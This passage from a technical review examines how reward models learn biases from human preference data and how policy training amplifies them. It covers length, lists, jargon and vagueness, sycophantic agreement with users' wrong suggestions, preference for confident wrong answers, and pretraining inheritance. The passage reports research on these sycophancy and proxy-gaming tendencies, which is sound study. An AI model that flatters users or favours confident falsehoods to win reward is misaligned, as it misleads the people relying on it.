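The first way to get a non-zero weight is for chosen answers to be longer than rejected ones on average, which makes μL non-zero. If C is zero, the weight reduces to 2μL/(βVL). In the tie example, with a length difference of one unit, μL is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the weight is 0.4, close to the exact value of 0.41.

The second route is leakage. If differences in length correlate with differences in accuracy, C is not zero, and the model puts some of the weight that belongs to accuracy on length. This can happen even when chosen answers are not longer than rejected ones on average, but the model then penalises length if C and μA are both positive.

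Moya and colleagues prove that either condition "generically" produces a non-zero weight. The exception is when raters choose on accuracy alone and the model can measure accuracy. Longer answers then win only as often as their accuracy warrants, so the two terms in the numerator cancel. A correlation between length and accuracy is therefore not enough by itself to produce a non-zero weight. The terms no longer cancel if, for example, raters also like length a little or the model detects accuracy poorly.

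More data of the same kind reduces random error but does not remove the weight that the reward model gives to length. Moya and colleagues show that the harm this weight does on new data depends on its size and on how far the link between length and quality has changed since training. Relying on length does no harm if the link has not changed, but it can do a lot of harm if the policy starts to write long, poor answers.

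Tie training adds pairs of equal quality that differ in irrelevant features, and picks the "winner" of each at random. Random winners add nothing to the average skew, but the pairs do increase VL, which is in the denominator. If a share t of the training pairs are ties, and the squared length difference in those ties averages T, the weight on length falls to at most

(1 − t)VL / [(1 − t)VL + tT]

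of its former value. With 70% ties and T equal to VL, this is 30%, which takes the weight from 0.4 to 0.12, as in the table. If the ties differ more in length, so that T is five times VL, a 30% share of ties cuts the weight to 32%. The weight on accuracy changes little because the tied answers are equally accurate.

In simulations with linear models, the weights matched these predictions. Moya and colleagues then mixed relevant and irrelevant features together, so that a small neural network had to disentangle them. When they reversed the link between irrelevant features and quality, a network trained without ties was right about 25% of the time, and training on more pairs, up to 128,000, did not help. With ties making up a quarter of the training pairs, the network was right about 70% of the time.

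The language-model test trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on 5,000 comparisons between invented hotels. Price, location, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Better hotels also tended to have newer buildings, bigger lobbies and more staff, but these features did not affect the labels. "Informative" ties paired hotels of nearly equal quality and gave one of them, at random, the best irrelevant features and the other the worst. "Ordinary" ties also paired hotels of nearly equal quality, but their irrelevant features followed quality as usual and so hardly differed.

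| Training data | Accuracy with the same link | Accuracy with no link | Accuracy with the link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| 30% ordinary ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| 30% informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

In a separate series of runs, a 10% share of ties raised accuracy on the reversed test by 11.4 points, about half the gain from a 50% share.

These results depend on knowing which features are irrelevant. The researchers knew this because they designed the hotels, but nobody has such a list for chatbot answers, and the researchers consider constructing ties automatically an open problem. They did not test ties declared by human raters. Still, when raters declare a tie between a long answer and a short one, they provide roughly the kind of pair that a developer would otherwise have to construct.

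### Weak preferences, disagreement and failed checks

Dropping weak preferences is meant to remove choices that were nearly random, but it can also reverse a result. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a concise answer, 10 of them strongly, and 40 prefer a fuller answer, 20 of them strongly. If the developer keeps only strong preferences, the fuller answer's share rises from 40% to 67%. The selection ratio is 3, because the filter keeps half of the preferences for the fuller answer and only a sixth of those for the concise one. A developer might want strong preferences to count for more, but this filter gives weak ones no weight. It could also change the mix of languages, because HelpSteer3's non-English raters gave more weak preferences than the others and so would lose more of their labels.

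Discarding pairs on which raters disagree rests on the assumption that at least one rater made a mistake. If a developer keeps only pairs on which n independent raters agree, the log-odds among the remaining labels are n times the original. For example, if 60% of people prefer the longer answer, it wins 69% of unanimous verdicts from two raters and 84% from four. When every pair has the same number of raters, this multiplies all the reward gaps by n and does not change the ranking of answers. But it also amplifies any bias the raters share, so filtering for agreement cannot remove that bias.

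NVIDIA used this type of filter for HelpSteer2. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the public release left out items with high disagreement. Those items had three to five raters each, so requiring all raters to agree would have widened some gaps more than others.

Attention checks are meant to catch people who click without reading, and excluding someone who fails removes all of that person's judgements. Little is known about who else these checks exclude. A check with an obvious right answer should mostly catch careless raters, but it may also catch people who read the language less well. Screening raters by their agreement with others selects for shared taste, as OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT may have done. Removing less consistent raters can also shift the results, as Ghafouri and colleagues found.

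### Why raters disagree

To find out what a disagreement filter removes, Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual raters' labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They called a pair disputed if raters preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were disputed, and in HelpSteer2, 24%. Three of the researchers then read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and classified the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair.

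| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between raters comes from differences in personal preference, not mistakes. Their evidence is indirect because they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. Two answers may differ in length, for example, but the raters may disagree because only one of them noticed a factual error. Even so, a filter that removes pairs on which raters disagree removes many in which people differ over length and format, features that reward models are often criticized for overvaluing.

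Majority voting keeps disputed pairs but discards the record of disagreement, and it often requires breaking ties. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that MultiPref's two expert raters disagreed on 50.1% of items, so a tie-breaking rule decides about half of the experts' "majority" labels.

A forced choice can also discard the fact that people would accept either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts. One example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia. For 79% of the prompts, two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three people.

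Chua and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of coexisting cultural viewpoints, but the 79% is weak evidence for that. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers that a majority accepted. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct viewpoints. The study did not train a reward model.

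Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, used DPO to train models on ratings that 1,095 people in the United States and Germany gave to single answers. Raters differed on about 85% of items, so requiring full consensus would keep only about 15%. Keeping every rating reduced the toxicity of the models' answers by about 53% more than majority voting did. Part of that gain may come from the larger amount of data, since keeping every rating gave up to 5,475 ratings, while majority voting gave one label for each of 1,761 items. A five-point scale also reduced toxicity by about 22% more than a two-way scale that left out neutral ratings, and leaving those out is much like dropping ties.

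### How reward models score disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset and found that the models scored the two answers in a disputed pair nearly as far apart as those in an agreed pair. A model that reproduced the split among raters would give disputed pairs a small gap. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined labels, predicted helpfulness on a five-point scale. It scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and some the other. When most raters had called a tie, the gap was 0.86. Random error in the scores can only increase these figures, because they are absolute differences, but that alone would not explain why strongly disputed pairs have larger gaps than ties.

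When a reward model gives each answer a single score, a small gap between two scores can mean either that people are indifferent or that they are sharply divided. Zhang and colleagues used small gaps to pick out strongly disputed pairs, and the standard models did slightly worse than chance, with AUCs of 0.44 to 0.49. Training on every rater's label did not help. Models that predict a range of scores for each answer predicted the preferences themselves about as accurately and reached AUCs of 0.58 to 0.65 on disputed pairs, which is still far from reliable.

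### The case for clearer labels

The argument for filtering is that unclear labels waste data and can hide the right reward. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, support it with a theorem about regret, the reward lost by picking a worse answer than the best one. If E is the squared error in the estimated rewards, regret is at most proportional to

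E^(1/(3 − 2α)),

where α runs from 0, with no restriction on how close preferences are, to 1, where the best answer always wins clearly. When E is 0.001, the term falls from 0.1 to 0.001 between those extremes.

They also simulated 16,384 training comparisons and made 10–80% of them ambiguous by replacing the true chance of winning with a random value between 40% and 60%. Regret on uncorrupted test data increased with the share of ambiguous pairs. This shows that corrupted labels do harm, but not that removing genuinely close pairs helps, because the random values were wrong and the test data used only the true ones.

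Stronger practical evidence comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which cut 40 million comparisons to 26 million. People checked a small part of the data using search engines and other tools, then language models and earlier reward models sorted the rest. A reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. On PPE Preference, a benchmark of real human preferences, the two models scored 70.6 and 64.2, respectively.

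Liu and colleagues report that both the quality and the quantity of the data contributed to the improvement in their tests. The curation also corrected labels, so the improvement does not measure the effect of discarding alone. Sorting data by agreement with an earlier reward model can also amplify that model's biases. If the model favours long answers, and the filter keeps every label that agrees with it but only half of those that disagree, labels that were evenly split between long and short answers become 67% in favour of long ones. There is no sign of such damage here, since the new model scored 82.6 on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to style biases, compared with 75.4 for the older one.

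### Benchmarks with the same filter

The choice of test can affect whether clearer labels appear to help. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical reward models on MultiPref, using either the share of raters who chose each answer or only the majority's choice. They tested both on PPE Preference and on RewardBench, whose designers looked for pairs in which one answer is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug in the other. The Brier score below is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

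| Training labels | RewardBench: accuracy / Brier | PPE Preference: accuracy / Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | 71.7% / 0.209 | 59.3% / 0.236 |
| Majority choice | 75.9% / 0.194 | 57.1% / 0.295 |

Majority labels look better than vote shares on the clear-cut pairs but worse on ordinary human preferences, where the model's probabilities were less accurate than a constant 50%. This reversal did not occur on HelpSteer3, where vote shares gave higher accuracy on both benchmarks.

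A benchmark that keeps only pairs on which raters agree has a form of verification bias, because agreement determines which of the reward model's scores get checked, much as a PSA result determines who has a biopsy. Suppose two models give the same scores to agreed pairs, but on pairs that divide raters evenly, one predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer the longer answer and the other predicts 78%. The filtered benchmark would rate the models equally. Restoring the disputed pairs would not distinguish them if the benchmark measured only accuracy, since either choice matches half of the raters. Comparing the predictions with several raters' votes on each pair would distinguish them, because the average log loss on these pairs is 0.69 for the first model and 0.88 for the second.

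Zhang and colleagues recommend using only high-agreement items in general tests where an AI judge compares chatbots. In the MultiPref dataset, such a judge picked a winner in 74% of the response pairs that annotators disagreed on, about as often as in pairs they agreed on. Of the 50 most divisive prompts Zhang's team found in WildBench, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's judge favoured compliance every time. Removing these prompts avoids penalising a chatbot for a defensible policy on refusals. In a test of reward models, however, removing them would discard the cases most likely to expose one-sided scoring.

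## Which biases reward models learn as proxies

A reward model does not always learn a skew in its training comparisons, and it can favour a feature that the labels did not. Researchers therefore need three kinds of evidence to attribute a bias to how the data was collected. First, the preferred answers in the training data must have had the feature more often than the rejected ones. Second, the trained model must respond to the feature itself, which researchers can check with counterfactual pairs. Third, training the same kind of model on different data must change that response.

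Each kind of evidence, on its own, is only weak evidence that comparison data caused a bias. Chosen answers may be longer only because they contain more facts, and a reward model that detects facts could predict those choices without rewarding length. Counterfactual pairs can show that a model rewards a feature, but it may have learned to do so before it was trained on comparisons. Retraining can show that new data remove a bias, but not that the old data caused it.

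A feature counts as a proxy only if the reward model's response to it also differs from what people want. If people choose lists when nothing else differs, a reward model that scores lists higher has learned their preference rather than a proxy. Researchers therefore need human judgements of the same counterfactual pairs, which few studies have collected.

### Five features in rewritten answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected such judgements for length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. One example question is about the health benefits of exercise. The plain answer says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and weight, while the jargon version says it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

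When a language model rewrites an answer to add a feature such as jargon, it may also change the wording in other ways. To account for this, researchers used a method called RATE, in which GPT-4o rewrites an answer to add the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. They compared these two rewrites without using the original, so both answers in each pair had been rewritten by the model.

The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions needed expertise, while crowdworkers in the US and the UK judged the pairs for the other four features.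 Judging the pairs themselves leaves more room for the researchers' expectations to influence the vagueness result.

Four reward models trained on version 0.2 of the public Skywork preference data scored the same pairs. On average across the five features, their preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. The average correlation between a feature and the preferred answer was slightly negative for people (−0.12) but positive for a reward model (+0.36).

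These averages combine biases with very different results. The models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, and the two conflicted on only about 15% of pairs. The models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time and people 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, and the models conflicted with people on more than half of the pairs. They also conflicted on more than half of the pairs for vagueness, where the models chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time. The models chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, but conflicted with them on 40.6% of pairs.

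Conflict rates depend partly on how lopsided the choices are. If a model and the human majority each choose the structured answer nine times in ten, they will conflict on only 18% of pairs even if their choices are unrelated. For jargon, unrelated choices at the reported rates would conflict on about 49% of pairs. The observed conflict was slightly higher, so there was no sign that the models' choices tracked which uses of jargon people would accept.

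The human judgements are also uncertain. Among the pairs with a clear majority, an average of 71.9% of raters agreed with the majority on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. If three raters chose between the two responses at random, an average of 75% would agree with the majority. The comparison is only approximate because raters could also call a tie, but part of the conflict on these two features is probably noise in the human judgements.

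### Why the labels do not fully explain the biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues searched 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons for the origin of the biases. When only one of the two answers was structured, it had won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it had won 54.4%. The reward models' preferences were close to people's on structure but far from them on jargon. If the models had simply copied the skews in the data, structure would have caused the most trouble and jargon much less.

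The models probably learned to favor structure because people really do like lists in answers to short questions, and the training data recorded this preference. Lists could still be a poor choice for a condolence letter, but the test did not include such requests.

People preferred the answer with more jargon in 54.4% of the training comparisons but in only a fifth of the rewritten pairs. The 54.4% would be hard to distinguish from an even split if it came from fewer than about 500 comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers. In ordinary data, jargon probably also comes with expert detail that people want. A dataset may then contain few comparisons that show what people think of needless jargon, and a model trained on it is unlikely to learn to penalise such jargon. In that case, the developers' choice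 of which answers to pair causes the problem, even though the labels are hardly skewed.

The models favoured vagueness and length more than people do, which is more puzzling because the training labels did not. Both features correlated with the labels about as strongly as with people's judgements of the rewritten pairs.

The rewriting may have changed more than one feature. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer is a series of labelled headings and the specific answer is continuous prose. A model that rewards structure would score the vague answer higher even if vagueness had no effect. Their example of a lengthened answer also adds technical terms. Correlated features can also distort what a model learns during training, through the leakage that Moya and colleagues describe.

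Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models may exaggerate small skews in the data, but the figures for structure cannot show this because they record only which answer scored higher, not by how much. If a model gave every list a bonus of 0.01, lists would win every pair in which nothing else affected the score. So lists could win 89.5% of the rewritten pairs even if the model had learned a preference no stronger than the 65.5% in its training data. To measure exaggeration, researchers would need to compare the size of the score gaps with how often people choose each kind of answer.

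### Retraining on rewritten answers

To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 comparisons per feature, most or all of them made this way.

| Feature | Change in how often the models chose it, in points (95% interval) | Change in conflict with people, in points (95% interval) |
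|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Average conflict fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. For structure and sycophancy, the models had not favoured the feature more than people did, so a penalty could only move them further from people's preferences.

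*RewardExplainer* (2026) reports a similar result for subtler biases. It generated explanations of one reward model's scores, identified six suspicious patterns, and used GPT-4o to add these patterns to rejected answers. Retraining on the new pairs improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks.

Both experiments show that a reward model's response to a feature depends on its training data. They are weaker evidence of where the bias came from, because the answer with the feature loses in every rewritten pair. Training on such pairs could lower a model's scores for vague answers whether the earlier high scores came from the labels, a correlated feature or pretraining.

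### How few comparisons can create a format bias

A cleaner test starts with data that lack a feature and then adds a known skew. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Lists to Emojis* with 71,600 comparisons from UltraFeedback. They deleted the comparisons containing bold text or lists and trained a reward model on the rest. They then added a small number of pairs whose answers differed only in format, with the formatted answer labelled as preferred, and trained further models. The table shows how often each model chose the formatted answer in 200 test pairs, where 50% means no preference.

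| Biased pairs as a share of the data | Model trained with bold pairs chose bold | Model trained with list pairs chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

A share of 0.14%, at most about 100 comparisons, was enough to raise the preference for lists by 20 points. Only the data changed, so there is little doubt that it caused the increase.

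However, the conditions were ideal for creating a bias. Only format could explain the added labels, and the rest of the data contained no lists that lost. In ordinary comparisons, many lists lose, and a list usually comes with other differences that could explain the preference, so a natural skew of the same size would probably have a weaker effect.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the 57.5% in the top row that deleting every example of bold text does not fully remove the bias. The evidence is weak because the margin of error with 200 pairs is about 7 points, so the true figure could be close to 50%.

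They also measured the preferences of existing models. For FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3, they also had statistics on the training data, which combined about 700,000 comparisons from public datasets.

| Format | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers | How often FsfairX prefers the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
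| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

In all six cases, the model's preference is in the same direction as the skew in its data. If the two were unrelated, all six would match about once in 64 times.

Zephyr, a policy trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, does not follow this pattern. Its preferences match the differences between chosen and rejected answers in its data for only two of the six formats. Zhang and colleagues describe its preferences for exclamation marks and links as consistent with the data, but exclamation marks were slightly more common in the rejected answers. Zephyr's score is a by-product of training a policy, so it may behave differently from the score of a separate reward model.

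### Comparisons that a reward model has to memorise

A reward model applies general rules to comparisons it has not seen, but can memorise exceptions in its training data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, used this difference to identify those rules. They trained the same small Llama model on 25 subsets of PRISM, and did the same with the English part of Community Alignment. Each comparison appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from five. They kept each person's comparisons together, so a model could not learn someone's tastes from one comparison and apply them to another it had not seen.

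They score each comparison by taking the average probability that models trained on it give to the person's actual choice, then subtracting the average for models trained without it. If the averages were 90% and 40%, for example, the score would be 50 points, and the comparison would be an exception to whatever rules the models had learned. They call this "counterfactual memorization", where the counterfactual is a change to the training set, not the answer. They then predicted the scores from 84 features of the answers, along with information about the people and the conversations.

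In PRISM, the best predictor was which of the 21 language models had written the answers. The reward models never saw the language models' names, but could apparently recognise their styles. They tended to favour answers from the language models that people liked best overall, and had to memorise cases in which someone preferred an answer from an unpopular one. Their rankings of the 21 models were close to the participants' ranking, with a rank correlation of at least 0.81.

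Recognising which model wrote an answer is a sensible shortcut in PRISM, because some of the models were better than others. The shortcut exists because of how the developers chose the answers, and it is much less useful for training a policy, where the same model writes all the candidate answers.

Two other studies find signs of this shortcut elsewhere. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that style features were enough to tell apart the answers of paired models, and links the shortcut to poor results from DPO. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how typical each answer was of each of ten language models, relative to the others. This correlated with the scores of all five reward models tested. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models.

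Reward models can't use such a shortcut on Community Alignment, because one Llama model wrote all the answers. They did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with no education beyond secondary school. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these people and the others in their English or choice of topics. But almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's developers had aimed at less educated people.

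Verhoeven and colleagues treat the second wave as an artefact of the dataset that the models memorised. Another explanation is that less educated people have somewhat different preferences, which a model trained mostly on feedback from graduates fails to predict. That would be a reason to recruit more less-educated raters. The data can hardly distinguish between these explanations, because less educated people from the first wave make up only about 2% of the raters.

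On unseen comparisons, the reward models tended to favour longer and more complex answers and, most clearly in PRISM, answers that complied with the request. They had to memorise cases where people chose a refusal or a brief, sometimes one-word, answer. Favouring length is reasonable when longer answers usually win, but the models also did so where it gave the wrong result.

The reward models also became most confident about comparisons in which one answer was clearly better, although the close ones might seem more worth memorising. In PRISM, this is partly by design, because the training objective accounted for how far apart people had scored the answers. But the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the objective did not.

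Verhoeven and colleagues present these findings as associations, not as proof of what caused the models' scores. They trained each model for three passes through the data, although accuracy on new comparisons was best after one and extra passes increase memorisation. The main patterns held for a model three times the size.

### Length bias since 2023

Length was the first of these biases to attract much attention. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that length correlated with the labels in preference datasets. Verhoeven and colleagues cite this work among several studies in which researchers replaced the reward model with a simple measure of surface features, with little loss in the final policy's performance. Zhang and colleagues found that chosen answers in Chatbot Arena votes averaged 192 words, while rejected ones averaged 160.

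Developers have since curated their data to reduce length bias, and some reward models now favor shorter answers. Fein and colleagues tested for length bias with school mathematics problems. For each problem, they had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. A model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often with and without the padding.

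All five reward models failed this test, but in different directions. The oldest, based on a small language model called DeBERTa, chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models chose it less often when it was padded, so a concise wrong answer could beat a long correct one. The newer models include the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, trained on Liu and colleagues' large filtered dataset.

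This seems to contradict Bharadwaj and colleagues, who found that Skywork models preferred padding more often than people did. But those models used an earlier version of the Skywork data, and the questions came from ordinary chat instead of mathematics. A longer answer to a general question may contain extra information, while tripling the length of a short calculation probably adds none. Even the newer models do not penalise length everywhere. On RewardBench 2 answers, the rank correlation between length and reward was 0.27 for the Skywork model based on Llama, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model.

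The reversal is some evidence that the data determine the bias, since the data were curated to change it. However, the newer reward models also started from different and much better language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

Fein and colleagues also found a bias towards confident answers. All five models preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front. Adding the phrase to the correct answer instead lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. This bias might come from raters, since the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study overlooked many errors in authoritative answers. Neither study tested this by changing the training data.

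The evidence that reward models learn agreement with the user as a proxy is more direct. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added a sycophantic phrase to part of the HelpSteer3 dataset, and a standard reward model trained on the modified data became vulnerable to flattering but wrong answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a form of label bias that predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correctness.

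### Biases inherited from the pretrained model

A reward model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before a developer trains it on comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that some of its preferences come from that text. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer. Models based on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those based on Llama favored words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom".

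The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words, before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. This suggests that the reward models inherited the bias, but developers might also have used different preference data with each family.

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings to rule out training differences as the cause of the gap between them. On about 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another source, more data reduced the gap, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to largely overcome it. Even after 100,000, a gap remained between models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, and those based on Llama and Gemma.

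The gap was also wide in a pair of reward models called GRMs, which were trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method is designed to preserve abilities of the original language model, and it might also preserve that model's biases. Two of the four models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study were GRMs, so some of the biases in that study could come from the language models or from comparisons outside the Skywork data that the researchers examined.

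Christian and colleagues tested words about values in one-word answers. They did not test length or format, and for those biases the evidence points more towards the preference data. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the reward model trained on data without lists showed no preference for or against them, even though it started from a version of Llama that often wrote lists, so a language model's writing habits do not automatically become a reward model's preferences.

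Zhang and colleagues also tested four reward models that were all built from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The models chose lists between 50.5% and 93.5% of the time and emojis between 15% and 70.5%, so their shared origin cannot explain these preferences. But all four chose bold text at least 77.5% of the time, a preference that could have come from Llama 3 or from a skew shared by their training data.

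The results of Fein and colleagues allow a rough comparison of two causes of sycophancy, the reward model's training and the language model it is based on. They took questions that a reward model could answer correctly, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and counted how often the model scored agreement higher. The rate was 31% for the Skywork model based on Llama and 24% for a model of similar size trained in the same way but based on Qwen. It was 58% for a third model, also based on Llama, which the Allen Institute had trained with its own data and methods. Training therefore made a difference of 27 points, and the language model a difference of 7. With only three models, and differences in method as well as data, this comparison is only suggestive.

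The language model a reward model starts from and the preference data it is trained on can both bias it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly prefer answers written by their starting model, whichever preference data their developers used. It also found that training on the data for Tulu, a family of open models, increased the preference for Tulu's answers.

Biases inherited from pretraining probably matter most where the comparisons provide little information. Most pairs of answers differ in length, and many differ in format, so the labels constrain the rewards for these features. But few pairs provide evidence of whether people would put love above freedom. A developer's choice of prompts and answers would therefore affect how much of the inherited bias survives.

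### The case for a collection cause

The last column of the table rates how strong the evidence is that the preference data produced each bias. People may also value a feature with a strong rating, so it is not always a mistaken proxy.

| Feature favoured | Skew in the data | Response when only the feature changes | Effect of changing the data | Case for a collection cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
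| Lists and structure | Structured answers won 65.5% of Skywork pairs that differed | Models chose them 89.5% of the time, about as often as people | Adding 0.14% biased pairs raised the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5% | Strong, but people share the preference |
| Bold text | More common in chosen answers | Strong preference in most models tested | Adding 0.70% biased pairs raised the preference from 57.5% to 88% | Strong, with some room for inheritance |
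| Compliance over refusal | Refusals lost far more often in Chatbot Arena | Not tested by rewriting | Reversing up to 1,000 labels raised accuracy on safety from 8.9% to 46.2% | Strong |
| Length | Chosen answers were longer in Chatbot Arena, but Skywork labels did not favour length more than people did | Some models reward padding and some newer ones penalise it | Retraining lowered the preference by 15 points | Moderate to strong |
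| Style of particular language models | People preferred some models' answers in PRISM | Not tested by rewriting, but scores correlate weakly with style | Reward models trained on Tulu data favour Tulu's answers more | Moderate, alongside inheritance |
| Agreement with the user | Skywork labels did not favour it more than people did | Models agreed with wrong suggestions in 24–63% of cases | A planted phrase made a model vulnerable to flattery | Moderate |
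| Jargon | Slight, at 54.4% | Models chose it 47.5% of the time and people 20.9% | Retraining lowered the preference by 26 points | Moderate, perhaps through missing comparisons |
| Confident tone | Raters overlook errors in confident answers | All five models tested preferred it | Not tested | Plausible |
| Vagueness | Skywork labels did not favour it more than people did | Models chose it about 61% of the time and conflicted with people on over half of pairs | Retraining lowered the preference by 30 points | Weak, because the origin is unknown |
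| Words such as "love" or "freedom" | Not measured | Differs between language models trained on the same comparisons | More comparisons narrowed the gap | Weak, with strong evidence for inheritance |

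## How policy training amplifies a proxy and feeds it back

Many of the skews that reward models learn are small, such as a preference of 53% to 47%. Policy training can turn a small skew into a consistent pattern in the policy's answers, because the optimiser shifts probability towards whatever scores higher, however narrow the margin. The trained policy often generates the answers for the next round of comparisons, so the pattern also affects which preferences developers can measure later.

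### From a reward gap to a habit

Developers seldom let a policy pursue reward without limit. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have moved from the starting model's, and β is the strength of the penalty. For any one prompt, the policy that does best on this objective has a simple form:

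new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β).

Suppose that answers with a certain feature score higher than answers without it by a fixed gap, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. Adding up the probabilities within each group gives

new odds of the feature = old odds × exp(gap / β).

In the example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, raters under strain choose a certain kind of answer 53% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.12. If β is 0.05, policy training multiplies the odds of that kind of answer by exp(2.4), or about 11. If it made up half of the answers before training, it makes up 92% afterward.

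| Strength of the penalty (β) | Odds multiplied by | Feature starts in 50% of answers | Feature starts in 1% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 65% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% | 3.2% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% | 10% |

When β is 1 and the feature starts in half of the answers, the policy uses it exactly as often as raters chose it. Any smaller β weakens the penalty and makes the policy exaggerate the raters' preference, even if the reward model captures that preference perfectly.

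The formula assumes that training reaches the best possible policy and that the model can represent it, but real training usually stops earlier. It also assumes that the gap is the same for every answer, and it applies to each prompt separately. If the starting model used the feature in all of its answers to half of the prompts and in none of its answers to the rest, training would not change how often the feature appears, because no prompt would have both kinds of answer to shift probability between. β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

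Training amplifies the features people value in the same way that it amplifies proxies. A proxy such as a cheerful tone can become more common alongside accuracy, but some proxies conflict with accuracy. An answer that endorses a user's false belief cannot also correct it, so training favors whichever kind of answer the reward model scores higher overall.

### Agreement with the user in human preference data

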